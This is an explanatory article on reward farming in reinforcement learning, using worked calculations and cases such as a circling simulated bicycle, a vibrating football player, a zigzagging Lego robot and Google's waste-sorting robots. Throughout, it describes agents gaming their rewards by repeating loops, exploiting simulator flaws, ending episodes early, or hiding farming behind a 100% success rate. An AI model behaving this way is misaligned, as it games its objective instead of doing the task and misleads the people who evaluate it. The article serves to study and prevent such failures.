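# Reward farming by robots and simulated agents: how badly specified rewards make repetition pay

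## How a robot learns from reward, and what counts as farming it

Reward farming occurs when a robot or simulated agent repeatedly collects the same reward instead of finishing the task its designers intended. It happens in reinforcement learning, which trains a machine by trial and error to raise a numerical score that stands in for what the designers want. If a sequence of actions raises the score each time without advancing the task, the machine can learn to repeat that sequence for as long as it runs.

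### States, actions and return

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains the method with a household robot that has to put away a mug. The *state* at each moment includes where the robot's arm is, where the mug stands and whether the gripper is open. The robot takes an *action*, such as closing the gripper or moving it a centimetre to the left, which leads to a new state. The training program then gives a *reward*, a single number that might be +1 when the mug reaches the sink, −1 when the mug breaks and 0 the rest of the time. The rule that picks an action in each state is the *policy*, now usually a neural network. The learning system that chooses the actions is the *agent*, whether it drives a physical arm or a simulated one.

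An *episode* is one attempt at the task. It starts with the mug on the table and ends in success, breakage or a time limit. Early in training, the policy is close to random. The learning algorithm adjusts it, episode after episode, so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

What training tries to raise is the *return*, the total reward of an episode with later rewards usually counted for less:

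G = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + γ³·r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ the reward at the second, and so on until the episode ends. The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 for the mug in the sink adds 0.83 to the return if it comes at step 20, and 0.37 if it comes at step 100. With γ = 0.9, the same reward at step 20 adds only 0.14, so a low discount factor makes the robot favor rewards that come soon.

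Calling a policy *optimal* means only that no other policy has a higher return on average. The mug and the sink affect the return only through the rewards, which somebody had to program.

### Why designers pay for more than success

The obvious reward for the household robot is 1 for a mug in the sink and 0 for everything else. Researchers call this a *sparse* reward, and an untrained robot almost never earns it. Suppose the robot has four possible actions and needs twenty correct choices in a row. Random choice then succeeds about once in 1.1 trillion attempts. Until the first success, every episode returns zero, so the learning algorithm can't tell which actions were better. Real tasks are easier because many routes lead to the sink, but a sparse reward still makes them hard to learn.

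In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind gave a simulated robot arm 7.5 seconds, or 150 steps, to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. When rewarded only for success, the arm could learn to lift a brick from the table or to stack one already in its gripper, but it never learned to do both together.

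Sparse rewards remain an obstacle for newer algorithms. *Beyond Pixels* (2026), a paper on learning rewards from a few demonstrations, notes that rewarding a robot only for success gives it little guidance for exploration. *RARM* (2026), another robotics paper, says that sparse rewards in long manipulation tasks force designers to shape the reward separately for each task. Dharna and colleagues report the same problem in the dungeon game NetHack, where winning is so rare that a reward for winning alone provides no usable signal, so researchers commonly train agents on the game's score instead.

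The usual answer is a *dense* reward, which pays at many intermediate steps. Extra payments that guide learning towards the task are *shaping* rewards. Popov and colleagues compared four versions for the full stacking task:

| Reward | Payment on each step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 1 while the bricks are stacked | No learning |
| Grasping added | Also 0.25 while the first brick is at least 3 cm above the table | Learns to grasp, very slowly |
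| Reaching and grasping added | Also 0.125 while the fingers are close to the first brick | Grasps much sooner, but gets no further |
| Distances added | Also amounts that grow as the fingers near the first brick and as the held brick nears the second | Learns to stack |

The best stacking policies succeeded from 95.5% of 1,000 random starting positions. The arm could also learn the task without shaping. When the team started episodes at points along the path of an already trained controller, the arm learned within a million steps of experience from a reward given only for success. This method needs a demonstrator or a controller that can already do at least part of the task.

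Once the designers add a reward of 0.25 for a grasp, they need to distinguish the *intended task*, a stacked brick, from the *proxy reward*, the sum that the program computes. Popov and colleagues warn that a shaping reward typically changes which behaviour is best, and that in a complex task a small mistake can make learning fail completely. Even a success-only reward is a proxy, since some formula has to decide from coordinates or camera images whether the bricks are stacked, but each added reward gives the agent something else it can collect without doing the task.

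### Reward hacking, and farming within it

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) calls it *reward hacking* when the written objective has an easy solution that "formally maximizes it but perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". Its running example is an office-cleaning robot, which can close its eyes instead of cleaning if it is rewarded for seeing no mess, or make new messes to earn more if it is rewarded for cleaning them up.

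Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) prefer the term in their title, *Specification gaming*, which they define as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". This differs slightly from the earlier definition, which requires the hack to maximise the objective rather than only satisfy it. Experimenters can seldom show that a trained agent has maximised its objective. For robots, it is enough to say that a reward-hacking agent earns high proxy reward by behaviour that does not serve the intended task. Both papers attribute the fault to the specification. Krakovna and colleagues add that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a poorer one would miss, so careful specification can matter more as algorithms improve.

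Reward farming is reward hacking by repetition. It needs a *reward loop*, a sequence of actions that returns the agent to an equivalent situation with a net gain in reward. If the household robot receives a reward of 0.25 each time it lifts the mug, it can repeatedly lift the mug and set it down. Each cycle leaves the mug where it started and increases the return. The cleaning robot that makes messes also uses a reward loop. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) describes another, in which a hypothetical robot vacuum is rewarded for collecting dirt and punctures its own bag so that it can collect the same dirt forever. In a well-known real case, an agent trained on a boat-racing game circled for points instead of finishing the race.

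In the mug and vacuum examples, each individual reward is correct, because the mug did leave the table and the dirt did enter the bag. The designers' error is in what the rewards add up to.

The brick-stacking project, by comparison, produced a one-off exploit. While designing their rewards, Popov and colleagues found an agent flipping the brick over, because the program calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick. Krakovna and colleagues explain that the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, which rises when the brick is turned upside down. One flip is enough, because the formula counts an overturned brick as a raised one. Better measurement removes the gain, for instance by also requiring the top face to be above the bottom face.

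In another mishap in the same project, some agents grasped the first brick but did not stack it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. Better measurement would not have helped, since the brick really was in the gripper. The grasping reward came on every step, so an agent could repeat about the shortest loop possible, holding the arm still for one step and gaining a little more reward.

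Agents can also score by exploiting errors in a simulator. Krakovna and colleagues show a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. In a hide-and-seek experiment that Dharna and colleagues recount, the hiding team learned to push a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, which forced it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. The reward for staying hidden was reasonable, and the fault was in the simulated physics. Dharna and colleagues separate flawed rewards from flawed environments because the first generally call for a new reward and the second for a repair to the environment, though they concede that the boundary is fuzzy. Farming involves both, since a loop needs a reward and an environment in which the rewarded event can happen again.

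Repetition alone does not prove that an agent has found a profitable loop. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained simulated agents in a small grid maze where they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides the reward for reaching the goal, the agents had three artificial "needs": to see new views, to grasp things and to open doors. Each need grew with every step, which lowered the agent's reward, and relieving it raised the reward. When the needs grew fast, many agents never finished and spent about half their actions or more picking things up and dropping them until they reached the 640-step limit. Metoyer calls this farming and distinguishes it from *wireheading*, in which an agent tampers with its own reward signal. In these experiments, agents could wirehead by using an extra action that reset all three needs to zero.

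Metoyer calculated that the key-droppers' average discounted return over 200 maze layouts was −0.94, while on every layout some route to the goal would have returned at least 0.97. Picking the key up again only recovered reward already lost as one need grew, and the other two needs stayed near their maximum. By the definition above, these agents simply failed to learn, even though their behavior looks like farming, because their loop lost reward overall and doing the task would have earned them more. With needs growing at that speed, however, the best route Metoyer found on 199 of the 200 layouts included dropping the key and picking it up again once, so a single repeat can be part of the best way to do the task.

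The stalled brick-stackers may belong with them. Under the rewards in the table, holding a brick earns at most 0.5 per step, or 75 over an episode, while the policies that stacked reliably averaged more than 100. An agent that only held its brick under those rewards was stuck at a lower total than it could have earned by stacking. The rewards may have been different when the team first saw the problem.

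For contrast, Metoyer ran a control in the maze that replaced the needs with a fixed bonus for each event. The agent could collect this bonus without limit and with no penalty in between. All 20 training runs ended in farming, with about 297 pick-ups and 77 bonus points per episode. Reaching the goal earned at most 1 point and ended the episode, so an agent that went straight there would have given up nearly everything it could earn.

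How to fix a loop depends on this difference. If finishing the task earns more reward than repeating, a better learning algorithm or longer training may get the agent out of the loop. If repeating earns more, better learning makes the problem worse because it brings the agent closer to the highest-return policy, which is to repeat. Amodei and colleagues write more generally that a wrong objective leads to harmful results "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". A farming agent can be useless for the task while being optimal for its reward and having a training curve that looks excellent.

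### How researchers collected the cases

For a long time, researchers shared such cases with each other mainly as stories. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman and colleagues, was to their knowledge the first published collection. It contains fact-checked accounts from people who work with evolutionary algorithms, which improve solutions by variation and selection. According to the paper, few of these accounts had reached print because researchers fix the bug, change the experiment and move on.

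A second collection from 2018, the online list *Specification gaming examples in AI*, merged several scattered lists and invited new submissions through a form. It is meant for behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions", which would exclude the agents whose key-dropping lost them more reward than it earned. By 2020 Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples.

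*AI Finds A Way*, by Dharna and colleagues including Lehman and Krakovna, is a sequel to the 2018 anthology and widens its scope to all of machine learning. The team asked for anecdotes through their networks and on social media, and wrote to researchers who had once told them a suitable story. They collected 26 cases from the work of more than 100 people. Ten come from public sources such as interviews, papers and blog posts. The other 16 are newly documented, though some of the experiments are years old, and two involve a StarCraft benchmark from 2019. Many of the 26 cases involve neither robots nor simulated bodies.

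First-hand accounts like these are good evidence that a particular exploit happened, but they don't show how often exploits happen, because the call asked for surprises, especially ones that might seem unsafe, and nobody counted the training runs in which nothing odd occurred. Measuring frequency requires experiments with a fixed number of runs, which are much rarer. Metoyer is one of the few to report such counts, and most of the predictions were fixed before training. In the key-and-door maze, persistent key-dropping appeared in none of 20 runs when the needs grew slowly and in 18 of 20 when they grew about five times as fast. In a second maze, it appeared early in training and then stopped, and every run went on to solve the task.

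## A sorting robot worked through: when repetition beats finishing

Whether an agent repeats a loop instead of finishing its task depends on how much reward each loop gives, how long each loop takes and how much reward the agent gets for finishing. We can calculate this exactly in a small example with invented numbers.

A robot sorts objects into bins. Putting an object in the correct bin takes two steps and earns a reward of 1. Placing the last object also earns a bonus B and ends the episode. The robot can take a sorted object out again, which takes two steps and has no penalty.

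Suppose one object is left. The robot can place it and finish, or it can leave it, take a sorted object out of its bin and put that object back. The second option takes four steps, leaves everything where it was and earns the robot 1 point.

### Finishing now or looping forever

Discounting from the moment of the choice, the two plans return the following. (Discounting from the first step, as in the earlier formula, would remove one factor of γ from every term and leave the comparison unchanged.)

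Finishing now: γ²(1 + B)

Looping forever: γ⁴ + γ⁸ + γ¹² + … = γ⁴/(1 − γ⁴)

Finishing gives the higher return if 1 + B is greater than γ²/(1 − γ⁴). The table shows the returns for a bonus of 10 and the bonus at which the two plans have equal returns.

| Discount factor | Finishing now, B = 10 | Looping forever | Break-even bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 0.99 | 10.8 | 24.4 | 23.9 |
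| 0.999 | 11.0 | 249.4 | 248.9 |

With B = 10, the best policy is to finish when γ = 0.9 and to farm when γ = 0.99, even though the bins, objects and rewards are the same. Kostrikov and colleagues call 0.99 a standard value.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that a discount factor of γ is equivalent to assuming that the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at each step. At γ = 0.99 the robot can expect to complete about 24 loops before the interaction ends, and at γ = 0.9 only about two. A bonus of 10 is therefore worth less than looping at γ = 0.99 but more at γ = 0.9.

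Looping a few times and then finishing is never the best plan here. After each loop the robot faces the same choice with the same numbers, so if one loop was worth making, the next one is too.

Sorting a fresh object earns the reward after two steps, while re-sorting one takes four, so a robot that started with ten unsorted objects would sort nine of them before it began to farm. It would look competent to an observer until it reached the last object.

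### The general condition

The same reasoning works for any loop. Let k be the number of steps in one pass, R the discounted reward from that pass, and V the best return the robot could get by leaving the loop now. Another pass is worth making if R + γᵏV is greater than V, or equivalently if

R > (1 − γᵏ)V

The right-hand side is the value that V loses by arriving k steps later. In the sorting example with B = 10 and γ = 0.99, a pass earns 0.96 and the delay reduces V by 0.42. With γ = 0.9, a pass earns 0.66 and the delay reduces V by 3.06. When actions have uncertain results, R and V are averages.

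If γ = 1, delay doesn't reduce a reward's value, so any loop with a positive total reward beats finishing when there is no time limit. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call this the "positive circuits" problem. They point out that no goal reward is large enough to solve it, because reaching the goal ends the episode, while the loop can keep adding reward forever.

Two papers on imitation learning derive special cases of this condition. In the method they study, a classifier learns to distinguish an expert's moves from the agent's, and the agent earns more reward the more its moves look like the expert's. One common version of this reward is never negative. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the expert reaches the goal in two moves. An agent could instead make the first move, step back, and make the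 first move again before finishing. At γ = 0.99, this detour earns less than finishing directly only if the reward for the first move is less than about 2% of the reward for the last. With a fully trained classifier, it would be about 63%, so the detour would earn more.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, assume an ideal classifier that gives a fixed reward for each expert move and none for any other. An agent that alternates between the two kinds of move just before the goal earns at least as much reward as the expert whenever γ is 0.618 or higher. Each of the sorting robot's moves takes two steps, so without a bonus it prefers its loop when γ is above 0.786, the square root of 0.618.

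### What trained agents did

Knox and Stone tested whether learning algorithms find such loops, using rewards from people. In an earlier experiment, 19 people had trained an agent by pressing one key for praise and another for punishment. The task was mountain car, in which a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. Knox and Stone built a reward model from each person's feedback and trained new agents on these models with different discount factors. Each episode ended after 400 steps if the car had not reached the top.

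At γ = 1, agents trained on each of the 19 models ended up with the worst possible performance. At γ = 0.99, this happened with 18 of the 19. The researchers watched agents from five of the models at γ = 1, and all of them were moving in circuits. With every model, agents collected more reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, where an agent considers only the next reward.

One weakness of this experiment is that the original trainers had taught agents that maximized only immediate reward, and they might have pressed the keys differently for an agent that also took future reward into account. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment and had 42 people teach a simulated robot to cross a small grid. Each robot used one of five discount factors from the start. Success again fell as the discount factor rose, and 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one loop with a net gain in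 reward.

The likely reason is that people praise more than they punish. In data from two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive reward than negative, including some whose agents played Tetris very badly. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) also reports that treating feedback as reward often creates such cycles, and recommends treating it as a comment on the agent's behaviour instead.

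### A time limit can hide the loop

Suppose the sorting robot has a limit of 200 steps, a bonus of 10 and no discounting. It can make 49 loops in 196 steps and then place the last object at step 198. This earns 49 + 11 = 60 points, compared with 11 for finishing at once. A larger bonus doesn't remove the incentive to loop, because the robot collects the bonus either way.

Both policies sort every object in every episode, so both have a success rate of 100%. A designer who checks only that rate will miss the farming. Average episode length would reveal it, because the farming policy averages 198 steps and the other averages 2. A count of placements per object would also reveal it.

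To time its finish like this, the robot needs a count of the steps remaining. If it has no count and loops until the limit, it earns 50 points, still far more than 11, but never finishes. The success rate is then zero, which makes the problem obvious. Giving the robot a step count can therefore make its farming harder to notice.

Designers of real robots have had to deal with last-minute finishing. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) describes legged robots whose reward for reaching a target is active only at the end of the episode. The paper warns that a policy can learn to jump or lean towards the target at the last moment. The episode then resets in simulation, but a real robot would crash.

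### Testing the obvious repairs

**A larger bonus** works only with discounting, and it has to grow quickly as γ approaches 1. It also has to be large enough to outweigh the fastest loop the robot might discover. If the robot learned to take an object out in one step instead of two, the break-even bonus at γ = 0.99 would rise from 23.9 to 32.3. A designer who had chosen 25 after watching the slower robot would then see the farming return.

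If the robot loses 1 point for removing a correctly sorted object, each pass through the loop loses a point and then earns it back. At any discount factor γ below 1, the earlier loss counts for more than the later gain, so the loop loses overall. Without discounting, the loop's total is exactly zero. Forty-nine loops followed by finishing then earn the same 11 points as finishing at once, so the reward favors neither. Adding any small penalty per step makes finishing at once the better choice.

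The remedy of Jena and colleagues for imitation learning works in much the same way. Their reward can be positive or negative, so a step away from the expert's path loses as much reward as the repeated step gains. They show that, with an ideal classifier, looping always earns less reward than finishing. Shaping with a potential function also subtracts reward for lost progress, and counting each object only once removes the second reward altogether.

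*Hierarchical Visual Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation in Densely Cluttered Scenes* (2023) uses a penalty of this kind in a reward for robots that handle many objects. A successful pick-and-place earns 1, and an action that sets the task back loses the amount of progress undone. This prevents the robot from profiting by repeating a placement only if undoing it loses at least as much as repeating it earns. A successful push earns 0.75, and a push counts as successful if it lowers at least one object. The robot could also farm this reward if it could raise objects again without losing progress.

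A removal charge also works only if removals are detected. Suppose the robot's camera misses one removal in ten. The average charge falls to 0.9, so each loop gains 0.1 on average, and 49 undiscounted loops add 4.9 points to the 11 for finishing. A stricter detector can instead deny reward to robots that complete the task. *CriticHack* (2026) describes a rule meant to stop robots from earning reward by moving the wrong object. The rule cancelled the reward whenever an object not named in the instruction moved. It failed on a drawer-opening task because successful robots also nudged the other drawers.

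If each step carries a penalty c, a four-step loop earns 1 − 4c before discounting. When c is above 0.25, every pass loses reward, whatever the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and B = 10, a smaller penalty of about 0.14 is enough to make finishing better than looping forever, because the penalties in an endless loop add up.

But a step penalty also makes it attractive to end the episode by failing. Suppose the penalty is 0.3 per step and the last object is wedged in a corner, so that placing it takes 40 steps. Without discounting, finishing gives a return of 11 − 12 = −1. If the robot can end the episode in one step by tipping over a bin, its return is −0.3, so tipping over the bin becomes the best policy.

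Jena and colleagues call this "termination bias" and tested for it in small grid worlds. In one, the agent had to open the red door out of four, but opening any door ended the episode. In worlds like this, where a wrong exit also ended the episode, agents whose reward was always negative learned poor policies. Kostrikov and colleagues note that even a reward that can be positive or negative tends to be negative early in training, when the classifier easily recognizes the untrained agent's moves. Agents then commonly learn to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

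Penalties can also cause stalling if they depend on what the robot does. The legged robots received larger penalties while walking, and discounting makes a penalty count for less the later it comes. They could therefore score higher by standing still and putting off the walk, so the designers added a separate penalty for stalling.

In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) tried removing the end of the episode. When the agent reached the goal, it moved to the start state, and later rewards still counted towards its return. For the sorting robot, this would mean that a fresh tray of objects arrives as soon as it places the last one. Sorting fresh objects earns a point every two steps and the loop earns one every four, so finishing the tray earns more even without a bonus, provided the next tray arrives promptly.

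In mountain car, the change improved performance at every discount factor from 0.3 upwards. At γ = 0.99, the agents needed 153 fewer steps per episode on average, but performance was still poor above γ = 0.9. Knox and Stone suspect that algorithms like this one, which mostly update their estimates for states near the agent, can get stuck when reward is generally positive. The agent gives states a high value just because it has visited them, so it stays near them.

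### How a real sorting fleet earned its reward

Searches of the web and of research papers turned up no primary source for a real robot that re-sorted objects for points. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the public list with 62 cases up to 2021, doesn't include one. A sorting robot that farms reward is still hypothetical, but engineers at Google had to consider the possibility when they built a real sorting robot.

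In *Deep RL at Scale*, Herzog, Rao and colleagues (2023) describe 23 mobile robots that sorted waste at 30 stations in three office buildings. Each station had bins for recycling, compost and landfill, and office workers often used the wrong one. Cans and bottles belonged in recycling, cardboard containers and paper cups in compost, and everything else in landfill (Google, *Robotic deep RL at scale*, 2023).

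Each episode covered one object. The robot earned a reward of 1 if it picked up a misplaced object, moved it to the correct bin and ended the episode, and 0 otherwise. Once the robot chose to end the episode, the system opened the gripper and observed where the object landed. For the main training runs, people looked at images of each episode and marked whether the robot had sorted an object. These labels were the reward.

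Under this design, the robot can't gain by repeating actions within an episode, because it can earn at most 1, and only when the episode ends. Picking up a correctly sorted can and putting it back earns nothing. Herzog and colleagues mention this "cheat" and explain that ruling it out makes the task harder to learn. A can held over the recycling bin is worth 1 if it came from the compost and 0 if it came from the recycling, but the current camera image may not show which, so they gave the robot's neural network a memory.

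In tests on nine difficult arrangements of waste, the full system sorted 84% of the misplaced objects and a version without memory sorted 70%. Before training the memoryless version, the team had removed training episodes in which the robot wrongly grasped a correctly placed object. They conclude that its lower score does not come only from being unable to tell which objects were already sorted.

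The design also brought back the problem of sparse rewards. To produce some early successes, the team used a scripted grasping program that worked about 20% of the time, along with simulation and 15 tasks that ranged from grasping anything to sorting correctly. Grasping was a separate task with its own reward, so the robot couldn't collect grasping points while it was supposed to be sorting.

Even this careful reward let the robot give up. In preliminary experiments without a realistic simulation of soft objects, the policy ended the episode immediately when it saw a chips bag. A failed attempt and no attempt both earned 0, so the reward gave the robot no incentive to try when it was expected to fail. The team then simulated bags that deform, which let the robot learn to press down and pinch them.

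In three deployments, the robots reduced the weight of misplaced waste by 53%, 52% and 39%. The reduction was smallest during the busiest period, when the waste was much more varied.

A robot could still repeat a loop across episodes by putting a can in the wrong bin, which earns 0, and sorting it correctly in the next episode for 1. Herzog and colleagues do not report this behavior, and their reward gives the robot no reason for it, because the return includes only rewards from the current episode. If the return also included later episodes, as in Knox and Stone's remedy, a robot facing perfectly sorted bins could earn a point every two episodes by misplacing an item and then correcting the mistake.

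## Progress paid in one direction: the bicycle, the football player and the Lego robot

The sorting robot could farm reward because it earned a point for putting an object in its bin and lost none for taking it out again. The rewards had the same flaw in three early experiments, with a simulated bicycle, a simulated football player and a real Lego robot.

### A bicycle that circled its starting point

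In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. A companion paper by Randløv, *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, describes the balancing half of the task. At each step the agent received the angle of the handlebars, the lean of the bicycle and how fast both were changing. It chose one of nine actions, each combining a twist of the handlebars with a sideways shift of the rider's weight. It lost 1 point for falling and earned 0 for every other step. To solve the task, it had to stay upright for 1,000 seconds, or 2.8 km of riding.

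That reward does not depend on where the bicycle goes. For the ride to the goal, Randløv and Alstrøm added a reward for driving towards it, but no penalty for driving away. The agent ended up circling its starting point with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. They observed that their reward function rewarded this behaviour.

Suppose the agent earned 1 point for every metre it moved closer to the goal and lost none for moving away. If the goal is distant, each lap of a circle brings the bicycle closer by the circle's width and then takes it back by the same distance. A circle with a 20-metre radius earns 40 points per lap, and one with a 50-metre radius earns 100. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 points once, plus any bonus for arriving. Without the bonus, circling earns more than the direct ride after about 3.1 km, whatever the radius. That takes about 19 minutes at the companion paper's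 speed of 2.8 metres per second.

So circling was the better policy if the agent didn't discount future rewards and had enough time, but probably not if it did discount them. A circle earns only about a third as much per metre ridden as a straight line to the goal, so an agent that prefers early rewards should ride straight first. It should start looping only near the goal, and only if the bonus for arriving is too small to outweigh the reward from looping. Randløv and Alstrøm's agent looped at the start. It was farming, because each lap gave it a net gain, but it may also have been stuck with a policy that earned less than the direct ride.

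The discount factor could explain why the agent stayed stuck. The companion paper used γ = 0.99, and Martin (2003), in *The Essential Dynamics Algorithm*, ran a version of the same simulation in steps of 0.01 seconds. With those settings, a reward one second away keeps 37% of its value and a reward ten seconds away keeps 0.004%. Even the smallest circle takes 45 seconds to ride. For much of the half-lap leading away from the goal, the agent would have had no progress reward soon enough to matter and no penalty for continuing. Penalizing movement away from the goal would have given it immediate feedback.

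The mechanics of a bicycle also favour circles. A bicycle that holds a steady lean turns steadily, and the turn keeps it from falling over. At 2.8 metres per second, the required lean is only about 2.3 degrees for a 20-metre radius and 0.9 degrees for a 50-metre one, while in Martin's simulation the bicycle counted as fallen only at 12 degrees. Riding straight requires an average lean of zero, and riding to a goal also requires control of the heading, which an agent can ignore while it learns to balance. Randløv and Alstrøm called circles of a certain radius "physically very stable". An agent that had only just learned to balance may well have been riding in circles already, and the new reward then rewarded it for continuing.

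Some later accounts change the details. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, write that the bicycle circled the goal at varying distances. Where it circled matters to the explanation, because a perfect circle around the goal never brings the bicycle closer and would earn nothing for progress. In Parr's lecture slides, *Shaping* (2024), the extra reward is for balancing.

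### Charging for the way back

Designers can remove the gain from repetition by subtracting as many points for moving away from the goal as they add for moving towards it. Slides by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate this with a short line of positions that ends at a goal. Every ordinary step loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 points for each step forward, a step forward earns 2 points and a step back still loses 1. Each round trip then gains 1 point, so without discounting an agent can earn more than 100 points by going back and forth forever. If the designer also subtracts 3 points for each step back, the round trip loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added anything. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved a general theorem about which added rewards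 leave the best policy unchanged.

Randløv and Alstrøm's final design eventually got the bicycle to the goal. Weyrer, Manzl and colleagues describe the 1998 design as two neural networks, one for balance and one for steering. According to Martin, the agent needed 1,700 episodes to ride stably and 4,200 to reach the goal for the first time, even with shaping rewards. It still tended to ride in circles, though these now drifted towards the goal, and it covered about 7 km to reach a point 1 km away.

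Martin's own agent did ride straight. Its penalty was the square of the angle between its heading and the direction of the goal, in radians, plus ten times the square of its lean. A bicycle circling far from the goal points in every direction equally often, so its heading penalty averages about 3.3, while a bicycle riding straight at the goal receives almost no penalty. After 40 to 60 falls the agent could ride without falling, and after one such ride it consistently took a nearly direct route.

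The reward alone can't be credited for this, because Martin also changed the learning algorithm and used a very simple policy, which computed the steering as a weighted sum of a few measurements. The task is surprisingly easy for such policies. Even when Martin picked the weights at random, at least 0.3% of the policies consistently reached the goal, and over half of those came within 1% of the shortest reported route.

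A designer can also keep rewarding progress in one direction only but limit how often the agent can collect each reward. In *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018), an agent within 200 metres of its goal earns early rewards, but only while it is getting closer, as with the first bicycle reward. Each location gives a reward only once, a rule the researchers added to stop the agent from harvesting rewards around the goal. The agent can still earn slightly more by taking a longer route past more locations, so the researchers report only the rewards for reaching the goal.

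### A football player that kept touching the ball

Ng and colleagues also reported the second case, which they credited to David Andre and Astro Teller. A simulated football player rewarded for touching the ball learned to stay beside it and touch it in rapid succession. According to Parr's slides, the player "vibrates" against the ball and never tries to score.

There is less evidence for the football player than for the bicycle. *Evolving Team Darwin United* (1999) describes the team that Andre and Teller entered in the simulation league of RoboCup, a robot football competition, in 1998. Neither that paper nor its longer version mentions a vibrating player. The case is therefore an anecdote, with no reported reward size, number of training runs or rate of touching the ball.

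Their set-up does show how such a reward could go wrong. Each player's program ran every 100 milliseconds, and the first test gave a team 30 seconds to score on an empty field, so a player could touch the ball at most 300 times. Suppose a run at goal took the full 30 seconds and included 20 touches. Without discounting, the goal would have to be worth more than 280 touches for scoring to earn more reward than standing still and touching the ball at every opportunity. The player isn't penalised when the ball leaves its foot, so it can collect the reward for another touch straight away.

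Penalizing players for losing the ball would be a poor fix, because it would also penalize passing and shooting. Andre and Teller's published scoring rules deal with the problem differently, although Andre and Teller do not present them as a fix. They evolved their teams with genetic programming, which varies computer programs and keeps the ones that score best. Goals were too rare to guide this search at first, so they also gave credit for getting near the ball and for kicking it.

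In the longer version, Andre and Teller explain that a player improved its kicking score when it kicked the ball and saw it roll just out of kicking range, so tapping a ball that stayed at its feet would not count. A player could still kick the ball, chase it and kick it again, but kicking could add at most a hundredth of a point in total. Each of the first 10 goals was worth 1 point, and a win was worth 20 points more than a draw. A team that failed to score on the empty field also received the worst possible marks for the later games.

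A large bonus for finishing works here because the total reward for kicking is limited. Such a bonus can't reliably outweigh a loop that earns unlimited reward, as the sorting robot showed. Once a team could score goals, the smaller rewards hardly affected its ranking. At the competition, Andre and Teller's team won one game, drew one and lost one, and 17 teams finished above it.

### A Lego robot that backed up along its path

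The third robot was physical. Vamplew (2004), in *Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning*, ran Sarsa, the learning algorithm that Randløv and Alstrøm had used, on a robot built from a programmable Lego kit. The robot earned reward for staying on a marked path. It could go forward, turn left or turn right, so its designers expected it to drive forward and follow the bends. Instead, it learned to zigzag slowly backwards by alternating two of its movements, so it drove along the first straight stretch, backed up this way and drove along it again.

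A robot without a reverse action can still move backwards if its turns do not pivot around its centre. Suppose it turns left by running its left wheel backwards while the right wheel stands still, and turns right by running its right wheel backwards while the left stands still. If the wheels are 12 cm apart, a 20-degree turn moves its centre back by about 2 cm. An equal turn the other way restores its heading and moves it back another 2 cm.

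Of the three agents, this one is the most likely to have found an optimal policy. Suppose each step on the path earns 1 point and each step off it earns nothing. A robot that drives the whole path but strays from it on one step in ten, mostly at the bends, averages 0.9 points per step. A robot that stays on the straight section averages 1, and no policy can do better, whatever the discount factor. A perfect driver would also average 1, so even a robot that never strayed would have no reward-based reason to prefer the whole path.

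Rewarding progress along the path and penalizing backward movement would have fixed this, but the robot's limited sensors made a reward based on position infeasible. In a simulation, the program that calculates the reward can read the bicycle's exact coordinates, even if the agent cannot. A physical robot has to measure its position, and a sensor that can only distinguish the path from the floor gives the same reading at both ends of a straight section.

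The designers instead added a reward for choosing the forward action. This needs no sensor, because the robot's program already records the commands it sends to the motors. It also makes the slow zigzag less attractive, but it doesn't penalize moving backwards. Much therefore depends on the robot's speed in reverse. As an invented example, suppose each forward step earns 1 extra point, and the straight takes 10 steps to drive forwards and 30 to reverse along.

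| Behaviour | Share of steps on the path | Share of steps forward | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives the whole path | 90% | 67% | 1.57 |
| Repeats the straight, 30 steps to back up | 100% | 25% | 1.25 |
| Repeats the straight, 5 steps to back up | 100% | 67% | 1.67 |

Because the zigzag is slow, the robot earns the most reward by driving the whole path. If it found a way to back up in 5 steps, it would again earn the most by repeating the straight. The robot also gets the forward reward for giving the command to drive forward, whether or not it moves, so it could earn both rewards while stuck against an obstacle on the path with its wheels spinning.

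### When a useful step becomes the aim

All three agents received a reward for doing something that helps with the task, and they could undo it without penalty and do it again for another reward. Marklund and colleagues describe the wider mistake as treating a means as an end. They quote a warning in Sutton and Barto's 1998 textbook that an agent rewarded for subgoals might achieve them without achieving the real goal.

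They also show that the mistake can be small. In their example, an agent spends most of its time in an ordinary state. Each attempt to leave has a small probability of moving the agent to a stepping-stone state, where it loses 1 point per step. From there it can reach a goal worth many points, after which it returns to the ordinary state.

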